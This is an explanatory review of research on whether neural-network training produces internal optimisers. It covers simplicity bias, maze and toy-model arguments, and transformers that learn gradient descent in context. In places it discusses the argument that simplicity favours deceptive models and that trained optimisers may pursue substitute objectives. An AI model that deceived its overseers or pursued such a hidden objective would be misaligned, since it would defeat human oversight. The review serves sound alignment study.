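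Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, also examined networks with random weights and attributed the simplicity bias to particular components, including the ReLU function, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, inherit the bias from these components. Designers can build alternative networks with a bias towards any level of complexity. The Oxford results with tanh support the view that not all networks share the simplicity bias, because changing one number at the start of training removed most of its benefit.

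Teney and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, argue that simplicity is a good prior on average but not the best one for every task. They trained networks with new activation functions learned from data and found that the best strength of simplicity bias depends on the task.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied larger networks, the CLIP models that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They strengthened the bias by using a smoother version of ReLU in some models and by scaling down layer normalisation in others. To measure the effect, they gradually blended one picture into another, changing only the broad shapes or only the fine detail, and recorded how much the model's output changed. They divided the response to broad shapes by the response to fine detail, and counted a model with a higher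 ratio as simpler. In one model the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as they smoothed the activation function. An earlier measure, based on the overall sensitivity of the output, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for the same models.

After further training on specific tasks, the models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images unlike those they had trained on, while the more complex models better resisted images altered to fool them. Chang and colleagues also argue that sensitivity alone cannot distinguish a complex model from a simple one with large outputs. Whether a change makes a network simpler can therefore depend on which of two reasonable measures a researcher uses.

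### Can a larger model be simpler?

Developers have made models much larger since these arguments began. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (2019) used a pattern known as double descent to argue that simplicity matters more, rather than less, as models grow.

As models trained on the same data get larger, their error on new examples first falls, then rises as they approach the interpolation threshold, the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then falls again beyond it. Every model beyond the threshold already fits the training data perfectly, so a closer fit cannot explain why larger ones do better. Hubinger concluded that the improvement must come from inductive bias. If this bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger models have found simpler solutions.

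Hubinger accepted that a larger model is more complex when measured by its number of weights, and probably also by Kolmogorov complexity, because the weights contain a lot of noise. His claim was about what he called "essential complexity", which would leave out the noise, but he did not define it exactly. He wanted to rebut the idea that large datasets and models make inductive bias irrelevant. Hubinger and colleagues had described internal optimisers as simple, compressed solutions, which would be a weak reason to expect them in large models if simplicity no longer mattered there.

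A commenter objected that double descent appears only when people train a model for far longer than necessary. Developers who stop training once performance on held-out examples stops improving see that performance rise steadily with model size, without a second descent. The commenter thought that larger models and better inductive biases both contribute to this gain at every size. Someone else assumed that larger models are more complex and concluded that double descent must involve something strange.

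Another commenter said that training a model of fixed size on more data leaves less for its inductive bias to determine, while training a larger model on the same data leaves more, because the larger model can fit the data in more ways. Hubinger narrowed his claim when asked whether a human's concept of a dog should be simpler than an image classifier's. He said that double descent definitely supports the claim only for models with zero training error on the same dataset, though he still thought larger models tend to be better at finding simple solutions.

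The inference also depends on the premise that training favours simplicity. Without it, double descent shows only that the larger models have a better inductive bias, not that they are simpler. The Oxford work gives some support to the weaker claim that networks favour simple functions, since the networks with width 1 could express extremely complex functions and still settled on simple ones. It gives less support to the claim that solutions keep getting simpler as networks grow. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected P(f) to change little once a network is large enough to express every function, and Mingard and colleagues found that calculations for infinitely wide networks closely matched their results from small networks.

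### Simple outputs and short algorithms

The Oxford experiments measure function complexity, which is how far a network's table of outputs can be compressed. A network that looks up stored rules and one that searches through possibilities have the same function complexity if they give the same 128 outputs. The first of the three questions about internal optimisers, whether simplicity favours search, concerns program complexity, which is the length of the algorithm that the network runs.

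In Solomonoff induction this difference hardly matters, because a function's complexity is the length of its shortest program and the prior favours exactly that program. A network has a fixed number of weights, so every setting of those weights takes the same number of bits to write out in full. Some settings implement short algorithms and leave many weights redundant, while others compute the same function in a roundabout way, and the table of outputs is the same for both.

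The Boolean networks are also too small to show whether search is a shorter solution. A function's whole truth table takes 128 bits, the same as 16 characters of code. A program that lists possible answers, scores each one and keeps the best would rarely fit in that space, so search has almost no chance of being shorter. It could save space only on tasks with an enormous number of possible inputs, where writing out every answer would take far more space than describing how to find one.

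Hubinger argues that simplicity favours deceptive models, and by simplicity he means low program complexity. Joe Carlsmith, who has analysed these arguments, explains Hubinger's measure as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a model's weights implement. Carlsmith thinks discussions of the subject are often too vague about what simplicity means and how gradient descent is supposed to select for it.

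A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* made a similar complaint and suggested that people stop using the word "simple". In machine learning it usually means either that a function is smooth, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, or that it has a short description. A function can have one property without the other. A line that wanders up and down at random in tiny steps is smooth in this sense, but describing it takes a long list of steps. A signal that switches abruptly between two values at regular intervals is not smooth, but it can be described in one sentence. Penalising large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights to fewer digits shortens the description without making the network smoother.

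The commenter's concern was that the case for internal optimisers relies on short descriptions, while gradient descent may favour smoothness. Even if smooth functions are usually easy to compress, training would not necessarily find the particular compressible solutions that contain a search. Chang and colleagues used measures of smoothness, as did some of the Oxford work. The Lempel-Ziv measure is closer to description length, but it detects only repeated patterns. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, yet a Lempel-Ziv measure would give them about the same complexity as a million coin tosses.

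Some recent theory tries to connect networks more directly with program length. Singular learning theory studies networks that learn by Bayesian updating of a prior over weights. One of its central ideas is that a solution takes fewer bits to specify if many nearby weight settings work equally well, because the exact values matter less. The theory usually assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, which makes it hard to apply to a model whose faults appear only in unfamiliar situations.

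In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq derives a limit on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks that also holds for inputs from a different source than the training data, and uses it to draw connections with algorithmic information theory. This brings the theory of networks closer to the kind of guarantee Solomonoff proved. Because the result is about Bayesian learning, it applies to gradient descent only as far as the two behave alike. It also starts from singular learning theory, and the post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that this theory explains why networks generalise.

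### Hope that the prior is not a true simplicity prior

Researchers disagree about whether a closer match with program length would be good for alignment. In the discussion of her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote that she saw no reason to think the prior of neural networks is malign, and that a simplicity prior seemed, if anything, like good news for alignment. Hubinger disagreed, writing that essentially all his hope for networks' inductive biases "comes from them not being like an actual simplicity prior". He cited Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* on the theory.

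Belrose replied that she had not meant the Solomonoff prior. She was researching the sense in which networks favour simple functions, and said she would be shocked if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. She and Hubinger therefore agreed that real networks differ from Solomonoff induction, but he thought a true simplicity prior would be dangerous, while she found the preference that networks do have reassuring.

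The Oxford results do not settle this. They show that P(f) tracks approximations to Kolmogorov complexity for 128-bit tables, which is a closer connection than Belrose expected. But these approximations would miss most of the programs that make the Solomonoff prior worrying, which are short but run long, intricate computations. An ordinary feed-forward network also passes each input through its layers only once, so it does a fixed amount of computation and cannot simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve. It could still run a search that fits within its layers, and the measured prior over functions gives no estimate of how likely that is.

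## The maze solver: why compression might favour an internal optimiser

A 128-bit function table is too small for a search to save space, but most tasks people care about are far too large to tabulate. Hubinger and colleagues argue that on such tasks a search can be the shorter solution, so a preference for short descriptions would favour internal optimisers. Their argument is theoretical, and they included no experiments because they expected internal optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

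### One long maze

In their example, a network receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. The training data contains only one maze, which is long and complicated. The network could store the correct turn for every junction, or it could run a general procedure that finds a path through any maze. Both solutions get a perfect score in training.

The stored list grows with the maze. If the path passes 10,000 junctions and each offers two ways on, the list takes 10,000 bits. A path-finder stays the same length whatever the size of the maze. Suppose it takes 3,000 bits, or 375 characters of code. It is then shorter than the list for any path with more than 3,000 junctions. A training procedure that selected the shortest solution would arrive at the path-finder for such a maze, even if it never used a second one.

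This saving is possible because the network receives the maze as input, and the maze determines the correct turns, so the list stores redundant information. The path-finder works out the turns each time, which takes more computation but less storage. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe an internal optimiser as a highly compressed version of the behaviour it produces. They expect the saving to be greatest on tasks with varied details and a common structure, such as chess and Go, where the same kind of look-ahead works in every position. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few simple rules give perfect play.

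The example shows that a general method can be shorter than a stored answer, but the shortest general method does not have to be a search. In a maze without loops, someone who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach the exit. This rule is very short, and following it does not require comparing routes or representing an objective, so a network that followed it would not be an optimiser by the paper's definition. Compression favours search only where no such rule exists.

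A search also needs information about its surroundings. One commenter on the forum version of Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' paper said that search generalises well only when a system can accurately identify its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. The rules for moving through a maze take few bits, but a network that acts in the physical world needs a much larger model of it, which adds to the length of the whole optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues note that this can be partly reduced, because an optimiser that can discover the important features of its environment while it runs needs less prior information about them.

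### Where the pressure would come from

The compression argument works only if training favours short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this bias to weight sharing and similar techniques, and to a network's limited size. A small network cannot store everything a hard task requires, so training pushes it towards compact solutions.

Weight sharing bears directly on the maze example because a path-finder repeats the same step many times. A network that applies the same weights at every step stores that step once, while a network with separate weights in each layer may need a copy in every layer. Experiments on transformers help to measure this duplication.

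It is uncertain how far any of these pressures go in practice. Hubinger and colleagues describe two extremes. A model that learns the correct output for each input separately, like a lookup table, will never be an internal optimiser, while a learner that looks for the shortest source code could more plausibly find one. They are less sure what realistic training would select.

The bias that the Oxford group measured might even favour the stored list. The network with the stored list gives the same path for every maze, so a table of its outputs for all possible mazes repeats a single entry, and a Lempel-Ziv measure would rate it as very simple. The path-finder's entries differ between mazes, and the same measure would probably rate its table as complex because it would not detect the short procedure that produced them. The path-finder therefore has lower program complexity but, by this measure,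 higher function complexity.

Training must also be able to reach the path-finder. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues say it therefore needs a route along which performance improves more or less continuously. A stored list can improve one turn at a time, but a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before it helps at all.

### A toy model of varied tasks

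Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument based on the variety of tasks, which doesn't require a preference for short descriptions. The work of finding a good action can happen during training, which tunes the network's rules of thumb, or while the network runs, if it does its own search. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Narrowing 1,024 candidates to one takes 10 bits.

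Their model has four quantities:

- N is the number of different tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions).
- P is the total number of bits that training supplies, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the trained network supplies through its own search each time it faces a task.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search.

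Training spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on rules of thumb and has to divide them among the N tasks. The network's search, by contrast, can concentrate entirely on the task at hand. The total for each task is therefore

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training arrives at the value of x that makes this total largest, with the restriction that f(x) cannot exceed P.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Suppose, for example, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². Each extra bit of search then uses about 2x bits of training's optimisation power, or 2x/N bits per task, and gives every task one more bit. More search helps until 2x = N, so the best value is x = N/2.

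| Number of tasks, N | Bits per task from training | Bits per task from search, x | Total per task | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 tasks, search adds almost nothing to what training can provide alone. With 100 tasks, producing the search takes 2,500 bits of training, so each task loses 25 bits of tuning but gains 50 bits of search. With 200 tasks, producing the search uses the entire training budget, so x stays at 100 for any larger number of tasks.

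Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. Plants face a wide range of conditions and mostly follow fixed policies, which have to be simple because selection is spread over all those conditions. Animals with nervous systems can work out a response to the conditions they are in. The comparison illustrates the model but does not test it, since nobody has measured P or f(x) for evolution.

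### What the toy model assumes

The model divides the training bits by N on the assumption that tuning for one task doesn't help with the others. Real tasks usually overlap. If every rule of thumb in the worked example served ten tasks, 100 tasks would behave like 10, and the best x would fall from 50 to 5. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague for a related reason. If an environment's broad features stay the same while its details are completely random, it is unclear how many different tasks it contains.

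The optimisation power needed to produce a search, f(x), must also be roughly independent of N. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it is, because optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment. A commenter objected that many problems are very hard in general but easy when they have a particular structure, so an efficient optimiser has to contain knowledge of its environment. The result depends heavily on f(x) being independent of N. If f(x) were N × x²/10, which matches the earlier function at N = 10, the two Ns would cancel and the best x would be 5 however varied the tasks were.

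Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that the cost depends partly on the environment, but expected tasks to differ mainly in how much optimisation they need. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither offered measurements.

The formula f(x) = x² also means that the first bits of search require almost no training. If a search instead required 2,500 bits of training before it did anything useful, plus the x² bits, it would be worth producing only for more than 100 tasks. Even then, gradient descent might not reach it, because the first 2,500 bits would bring no improvement. The model ignores this problem by assuming that training finds the best division.

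Limited computing power also caps x. If the network could supply at most 20 bits of search, then with 100 tasks it would supply 20 instead of 50, and the total for each task would be 116. The model also treats a bit of tuning and a bit of search as interchangeable, and it is not obvious how to count bits for gradient descent. When a commenter raised this, someone suggested measuring what fraction of all weight settings reaches the same training loss.

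Hubinger and colleagues infer from the model that training many separate systems on narrow tasks might reduce the chance of internal optimisers. But in their maze example, a strong enough preference for short descriptions would still select the path-finder, even though N = 1.

### Can rules of thumb be enough?

Hubinger and colleagues pointed to board games as tasks on which tuning alone does not scale. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi, combines a trained network with a tree search that its developers programmed. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network without the programmed search would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

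A commenter doubted this and expected AlphaZero's network to play very well even without the tree search. The commenter thought a large collection of rules of thumb could reach any level of performance, given enough capacity and training. The commenter also noted that AlphaZero's search simulates the game using its exact rules. Systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such simulator, and their developers left most of the optimisation to training. Nobody in the discussion could say whether these networks had learned to search internally. Later work on chess and Sokoban networks examines that question directly.

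Another participant offered a counterexample. On each turn, a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides whether the player has won. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of moves. The scrambling leaves no visible pattern, so a player has to calculate where sequences lead. The starting string is random, so a network can't simply memorise the winning moves.

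The first commenter agreed but limited the claim to realistic tasks, which they could not define. They also thought that a trained system might have broad abilities without dividing neatly into a search procedure and an objective, and gave humans as an example. It would then be less clear what the system would pursue in unfamiliar situations, which could make it either more or less dangerous.

### The objection from fixed computation

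*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) criticises the compression argument. Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, and a thermostat evaluates none.

Vendrov thinks people expect to find search in networks partly because programmers write so much of it. Programmers prefer short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's, and without limits on computation, the shortest program is usually a search with a simple objective. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

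Gradient descent works under different conditions. Vendrov describes a network limited to 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answers within these limits. A search uses computation and memory that the network could otherwise use to run a better set of rules.

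Vendrov's network can perform 5 billion operations in total. If evaluating one candidate took 500 million of them, the network could compare ten candidates and do nothing else. A network without search could use all 5 billion to produce one good answer. In the maze, a path-finder that advanced one square per step could not search beyond 50 squares, whereas reading out a stored list takes hardly any computation. Vendrov thought training might well produce a "diffuse bundle of heuristics", but said nobody really knows what kinds of programs gradient descent selects in realistic settings.

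This objection would be weak if training strongly favoured short descriptions, because the saving in length might then outweigh the extra computation. Vendrov doubts that training has this strong preference. In the discussion below his post, he said that gradient descent favours weights with a small sum of squares, which is not the same as having a short description.

A commenter defended the link with description length by arguing that simple behaviour takes up larger regions of weight space, which training is more likely to find. Vendrov asked for the short description of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The commenter replied that "short" is relative and could mean 500 gigabytes.

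Vendrov then gave the example of a model that multiplies its inputs by a single square matrix. For almost every matrix, no description of the model's behaviour is shorter than the matrix itself, so the pressure towards shorter descriptions is negligible. The Oxford experiments suggest that networks with several layers are different, but they don't show whether short search procedures take up more of the parameter space than long lists of rules.

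### Vendrov's exceptions and the genome bottleneck

Vendrov expects a network to learn search in some tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving a new random maze in every episode. There may be no shortcut that takes less computation than searching, and the preference for simplicity could then lead the network to learn search. The toy model also favours search most in this kind of environment, because tuning for one maze helps little with the next.

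Vendrov also limits his conclusion to search, leaving out other processes that might count as optimisation. A thermostat, for example, compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. Gradient descent might produce much more elaborate controllers, with internal representations of the outcomes they steer towards. Vendrov suspects that at a given level of ability such controllers are less likely than searches to fail catastrophically in new situations, but he notes that both could be lethal if they were capable enough.

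Evolution is his remaining exception. Hubinger and colleagues call DNA an information funnel, because evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or around 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome cannot specify each connection separately, so evolution had to find compact instructions for building a brain. If search algorithms are compact, this pressure may have helped to produce them.

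Gradient descent sets each weight directly, without such a bottleneck, so the human brain is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears. Vendrov thought that future training methods might introduce one, for example if training ran on many computers with slow connections between them. Hubinger and colleagues mention another case, a system that learns to design network architectures, which would need a single compact policy for many problems.

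The bottleneck affects objectives as well as search. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected its spread. A brain that pursued evolution's training objective would have needed an inborn model of genetics, which would have taken many bits to specify. Food and pain take far fewer because they relate directly to sensory input. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to explain why a bottleneck could favour an optimiser with a substitute objective over one with the training objective.

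A commenter thought that Vendrov overestimated the importance of the bottleneck and that humans could hardly have been so successful without search. Vendrov replied that language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate, explain human success better than individual skill at searching. The commenter answered that search could be useful in general even if it is not what distinguishes humans from other species.

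### Wentworth's reply

Vendrov had quoted alignment researcher John Wentworth's version of the compression argument. Wentworth replied that Vendrov's picture of search was too narrow. He described a general-purpose search as one that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Listing candidate plans and evaluating each one is a very inefficient way to do this. People planning a shopping trip, for example, find a free hour, then choose a convenient shop and fill in the details later, rather than comparing thousands of complete plans.

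His first argument was that general methods exist for producing rules of thumb. One method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, so the straight-line distance helps indicate which passages to try first in the real maze. The same rule works for many starting points and exits. A network could combine a compact search with a few rules like this and largely avoid the drawback that Vendrov described.

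The second argument is that a general search procedure can be reused. Finding a route across a large maze involves finding routes between points along the way, and a procedure that accepts any start and finish can solve these smaller problems too. One compact procedure then does work that would otherwise need many specialised ones, which gives it an advantage in both length and usefulness.

Vendrov added both arguments to the caveats in his post. He told Wentworth that they had made him much more inclined to expect efficient search algorithms in networks, despite the computation search requires. But he thought the second argument applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same procedure repeatedly, and not to transformers, which were already popular. He still rejected the claim that gradient descent favours short descriptions. Wentworth's reply shows how search could need little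 enough computation to be useful, but it does not settle that disagreement.

Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, using the same weights to produce each word. Their computation is therefore no longer limited to 50 or so steps in sequence, and they can repeat a procedure without storing a new copy of it. Vendrov's limit still applies within each pass. A search written out in words is also easier to notice than one inside the network's layers, provided the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer.

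### Which premises experiments could test

Researchers could test the single-maze claim by varying the length and number of training mazes. If pressure for short descriptions is strong, networks should need fewer training mazes to learn general path-finding as the mazes get longer, because longer mazes lengthen the stored lists but not the path-finding algorithm. If networks trained on one very long maze always fail on new ones, either the pressure is too weak or training cannot find the algorithm.

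An experimenter can also test the role of weight sharing by training two networks that do the same amount of computation, one that reuses the same weights at each step and one that has separate weights for each step. If the first learns general solutions from fewer mazes, sharing contributes to the effect. To test Vendrov's objection, the experimenter can keep the shared weights and vary the number of steps. Search should then become more common as the steps increase, and a network that searches may improve if given more steps after training.

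A network that solves new mazes may not be searching, since a wall-following rule might solve them too. To tell, researchers would have to look for candidate paths inside the network, or change its internal representation of the goal and see whether it plans a route to the new goal. The second test suits Wentworth's definition, because search as he defines it should accept a different goal without retraining.

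The toy model is harder to test because there is no agreed way to measure P, x and f(x). Researchers could still test its main prediction, that networks rely more on search as tasks become more varied, if they could recognise search in a network. Hubinger and colleagues saw this as an obstacle in 2019 because there was no general, precise definition of an optimiser and researchers had limited means of interpreting networks. *Searching for Search* (2022) describes the same difficulty, noting that some algorithms clearly qualify as search but that the full range seems much larger and more flexible than the usual examples. Researchers who look only for a tree of candidate moves could therefore miss other kinds of search.

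## Transformers that learn gradient descent: how weight sharing changes the cost of a loop

The path-finder in the maze example repeats one step many times, so the number of weights it needs depends on whether the repetitions can share them. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* used this point to question the claim that optimisers are simple. In a basic feed-forward network, each weight acts once per forward pass (a single run from input to output), so a search that improves its answer 20 times needs 20 separately trained pieces of network. The commenter thought optimisation algorithms were not even remotely compressible in such a network, however short they are in a programming language.

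### What the copies cost

Suppose an optimiser needs 20 steps in sequence, and each step takes a million weights. A network needs 20 million weights if each step has its own, but only one million if the steps share them. The amount of computation is the same, because the data pass through a million weights 20 times in both cases.

Without weight sharing, the network needs a separate copy of the path-finder's repeated step for each repetition, which can make the path-finder larger than the stored list of turns. The path-finder took 3,000 bits, and the list for 10,000 junctions took 10,000. If the repeated step accounts for 2,000 of the path-finder's bits, 20 copies take 40,000 bits, four times as many as the list. Longer mazes also tend to need more repetitions, so without sharing, the path-finder grows with the maze too.

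The number of weights is only one measure of simplicity. A description of the larger network could list the weights for one step and state that the other 19 steps are identical, so its shortest description is hardly longer than the shared network's. The copies add much complexity only if training has to find each one independently.

Random sampling of weights, which the Oxford group found to be a fair approximation to gradient descent in small networks, draws the weights of separate layers independently. If one in 1,024 settings of a layer's weights performs the step, a network that reuses the same layer for every step has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ of containing the whole loop. With 20 separate layers, the probability is (2⁻¹⁰)²⁰ = 2⁻²⁰⁰. The loop therefore takes 10 bits to specify with sharing and 200 without.

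The commenter saw a similar problem in gradient descent, although it does not draw layers at random. Gradient descent calculates the change to each weight from the current values of the others, without accounting for how those will change in the same update. Without shared weights, each part of the network must therefore learn the step separately. With shared weights, all the repetitions of the step contribute to a single adjustment, which then applies to all of them.

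*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* makes the same argument at greater length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, compares training to natural selection, which gave humans goals of their own. The post replies that genes, unlike weights, are well suited to loops. A cell can use one gene to make the same protein many times, and a neuron can fire many times, so a single mutation can add a structure that acts repeatedly. In a network without weight sharing, adding a loop would take many coordinated changes.

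The post also questions Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a network's limited size favours search. A small network without shared weights has room for only a few repetitions of a step, so limited size may count against iterative search. The post excludes recurrent networks from this argument, and its author admits finding networks with built-in loops more worrying.

### Where networks reuse weights

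Sharing weights between steps reduces the number an iterative optimiser needs only if the result of one step can feed into the next. The table gives the number of weights needed for the 20 steps in the example.

| Where the network reuses weights | Example | Can each use build on the last? | Weights for 20 steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across positions | Convolution, attention | No | 20 million |
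| Across depth | Looped transformer | Yes | 1 million |
| Across time | Recurrent network | Yes | 1 million |
| Through generated text | Language model that writes out its reasoning | Yes, through the words it writes | 1 million, if one pass can do a step |

A convolution applies the same filter to every part of an image. Similarly, a transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and applies each layer's weights to all of them, including the weights for attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The commenter accepted that this gives transformers somewhat better access to loops, but pointed out that the repetitions within a layer run in parallel. One layer could score 20 candidates stored at 20 positions, but it could not improve a single candidate 20 times. Sharing weights across positions may therefore help a search that compares existing candidates, but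 do little for one that refines an answer step by step.

Recurrent networks were the commenter's main exception, because each step starts from the result of the last. A looped transformer does the same across its layers by passing the data through one layer, or block of layers, several times before giving an answer. Designers can therefore add repetitions without adding weights.

A language model also reuses its weights for each token it writes, taking the earlier tokens as input. A reader of the unfinished post asked whether a long chain of thought was itself a looping algorithm. The author agreed that it was, but distinguished it from an optimiser that runs inside a single forward pass.

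In this outer loop, later passes can reuse some stored results from earlier ones, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. A looped transformer passes on its whole hidden state, the list of numbers it holds for each token, which can contain far more information.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

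Standard transformers have separate weights in each layer, so the commenter's argument implies that they should rarely learn an iterative optimiser. Research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, provides a test. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed that one attention layer can do this by taking a step of gradient descent on the examples.

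In their basic task, the prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and the correct output yᵢ, followed by a new input x_q. The outputs follow a linear rule y = Wx, and the network has to predict the output for x_q without being told W. Ordinary gradient descent would start with a guess for W and reduce the squared error on the examples:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, one step changes W by

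ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

When the initial guess is W = 0, this becomes (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for the new input after one step is therefore

ΔW x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

The dot product xᵢ · x_q multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds the results. The prediction is therefore a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one.

An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It uses trained matrices to turn each token into a key, a query and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every example's key, multiplies each example's value by the matching dot product, sums the results and applies a final matrix. Standard attention also uses softmax to convert the dot products into proportions. Von Oswald and colleagues left out softmax, which makes the attention linear.

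Each token in their construction holds an input and an output side by side, with a zero in place of the unknown output. The matrices then need to do very little:

- the key and query matrices copy the input part of the token
- the value matrix copies the output part with its sign reversed
- the final matrix multiplies the result by η/N

The layer adds −ΔW x_q to the zero, and reversing the sign at the end gives the prediction. The minus sign is useful because the layer also updates the examples, subtracting from each output the part that the step already accounts for. The next layer can then work on what remains. Gradient descent normally changes a model's weights, but this construction gets the same predictions by changing the data instead.

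For example, let the hidden rule be y = 3x, with the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), a new input of 4 and η/N = 0.1. The first layer predicts

0.1 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 6

The correct answer is 12. The layer also reduces the example outputs from 3 and 6 to 1.5 and 3. A second layer with identical weights adds 0.1 × [1.5 × 4 + 3 × 8] = 3, for a total of 9, and a third brings the total to 10.5. The error halves with each layer, so ten layers would give about 11.99.

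A looped transformer could take all ten steps with one layer's weights, since every layer can use the same matrices. In von Oswald and colleagues' main experiments, each token held ten input numbers and one output number. A layer with four 11 by 11 matrices has 484 weights, so 20 separate layers would have 9,680.

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds the weights that implement gradient descent. They trained a single linear attention layer on freshly generated problems, each with its own random rule and ten examples. They scored only the final prediction and never told the network to use gradient descent. The trained layer did exactly as well as one gradient step with the best learning rate, and its predictions were almost identical, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. The trained weights also matched the ones the group had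 constructed, after allowing for different ways of writing the same weights.

The group reported similar results for transformers with several layers, with K layers corresponding to K steps of gradient descent. These deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by adjusting for the curvature of the error. The group concluded that trained transformers can become mesa-optimisers, but expected its findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, which may have several mechanisms.

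The one-layer result is weaker evidence of search than the term "gradient descent" might lead readers to expect. The layer does not compare alternative answers, and it need not compute the squared error. The formula for one step from zero can equally describe a rule of thumb that gives similar examples more influence. Von Oswald and colleagues note the close connection with kernel smoothing, a standard method that predicts from nearby examples. Several layers that keep reducing the remaining error come closer to optimisation, but they refine one solution and do not search through a set of plans.

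After finding a paper on gradient descent inside transformers, the unfinished post's author also reconsidered, first conceding that the argument about loops was wrong, then deciding that it survived. The gradient descent was of an unusual form, and had appeared in simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems. A reply under the post had cited *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, which reviews two papers on the idea and finds neither persuasive.

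Another reply argued that self-attention already performs most of the operations in a gradient step, which would explain why the copies were not prohibitively hard to learn. Someone else added that training will reinforce a step that reduces the error even if no other layer is doing anything similar. In the numerical example, the first layer moves the prediction from 0 to 6 on its own, and each further layer reduces the error more. A planner that becomes useful only when most of its steps are in place would be harder to learn. The first person therefore accepted that most other optimisation algorithms might still be prohibitively hard to learn.

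Theoretical work distinguishes what a transformer can represent from what it learns. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) emphasises that even a very flexible network needs particular weights to run an algorithm, and training may not reach them. Preconditioned gradient descent uses different step sizes in different directions, which helps when the error is much steeper in some directions than in others.

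*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) studies a one-layer linear transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence. It gives a condition under which training produces an internal optimiser, and shows that without this condition the network does not generally perform plain gradient descent. Even an internal optimiser recovers the true pattern only under a further condition. Simulations supported these results, but the theory does not cover larger models.

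Researchers also disagree about which algorithm networks with several layers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account and needs fewer steps. Suppose the error is 1/2 and gradient descent halves it at each step. It takes nine more steps to get below 1/1,000. A method that squares the error at each step needs only four, going from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. If a simplicity prior penalises separate copies of a step, a network without weight sharing may do better with a few powerful steps than with many simple ones. The penalty could then affect which optimiser a network learns as well as whether it learns one.

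### Looped transformers

If the copying argument is right, transformers that reuse a layer should learn iterative optimisers more easily. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) starts from this idea, suggesting that sharing parameters across layers could in principle give a better inductive bias for learning them. It describes as open the question of whether training an ordinary multi-layer transformer converges to several steps of gradient descent.

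Later theoretical papers confirm that the looped model can take several gradient steps but disagree about how much the extra steps help. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that, in the earlier analysis, adding loops never brings the model's loss below that of a transformer taking a single gradient step. In its own analysis, the best looped model with two or more loops has a strictly lower loss than a one-layer model without loops, and the number of loops needed for a very small loss grows only logarithmically with the number of input dimensions.

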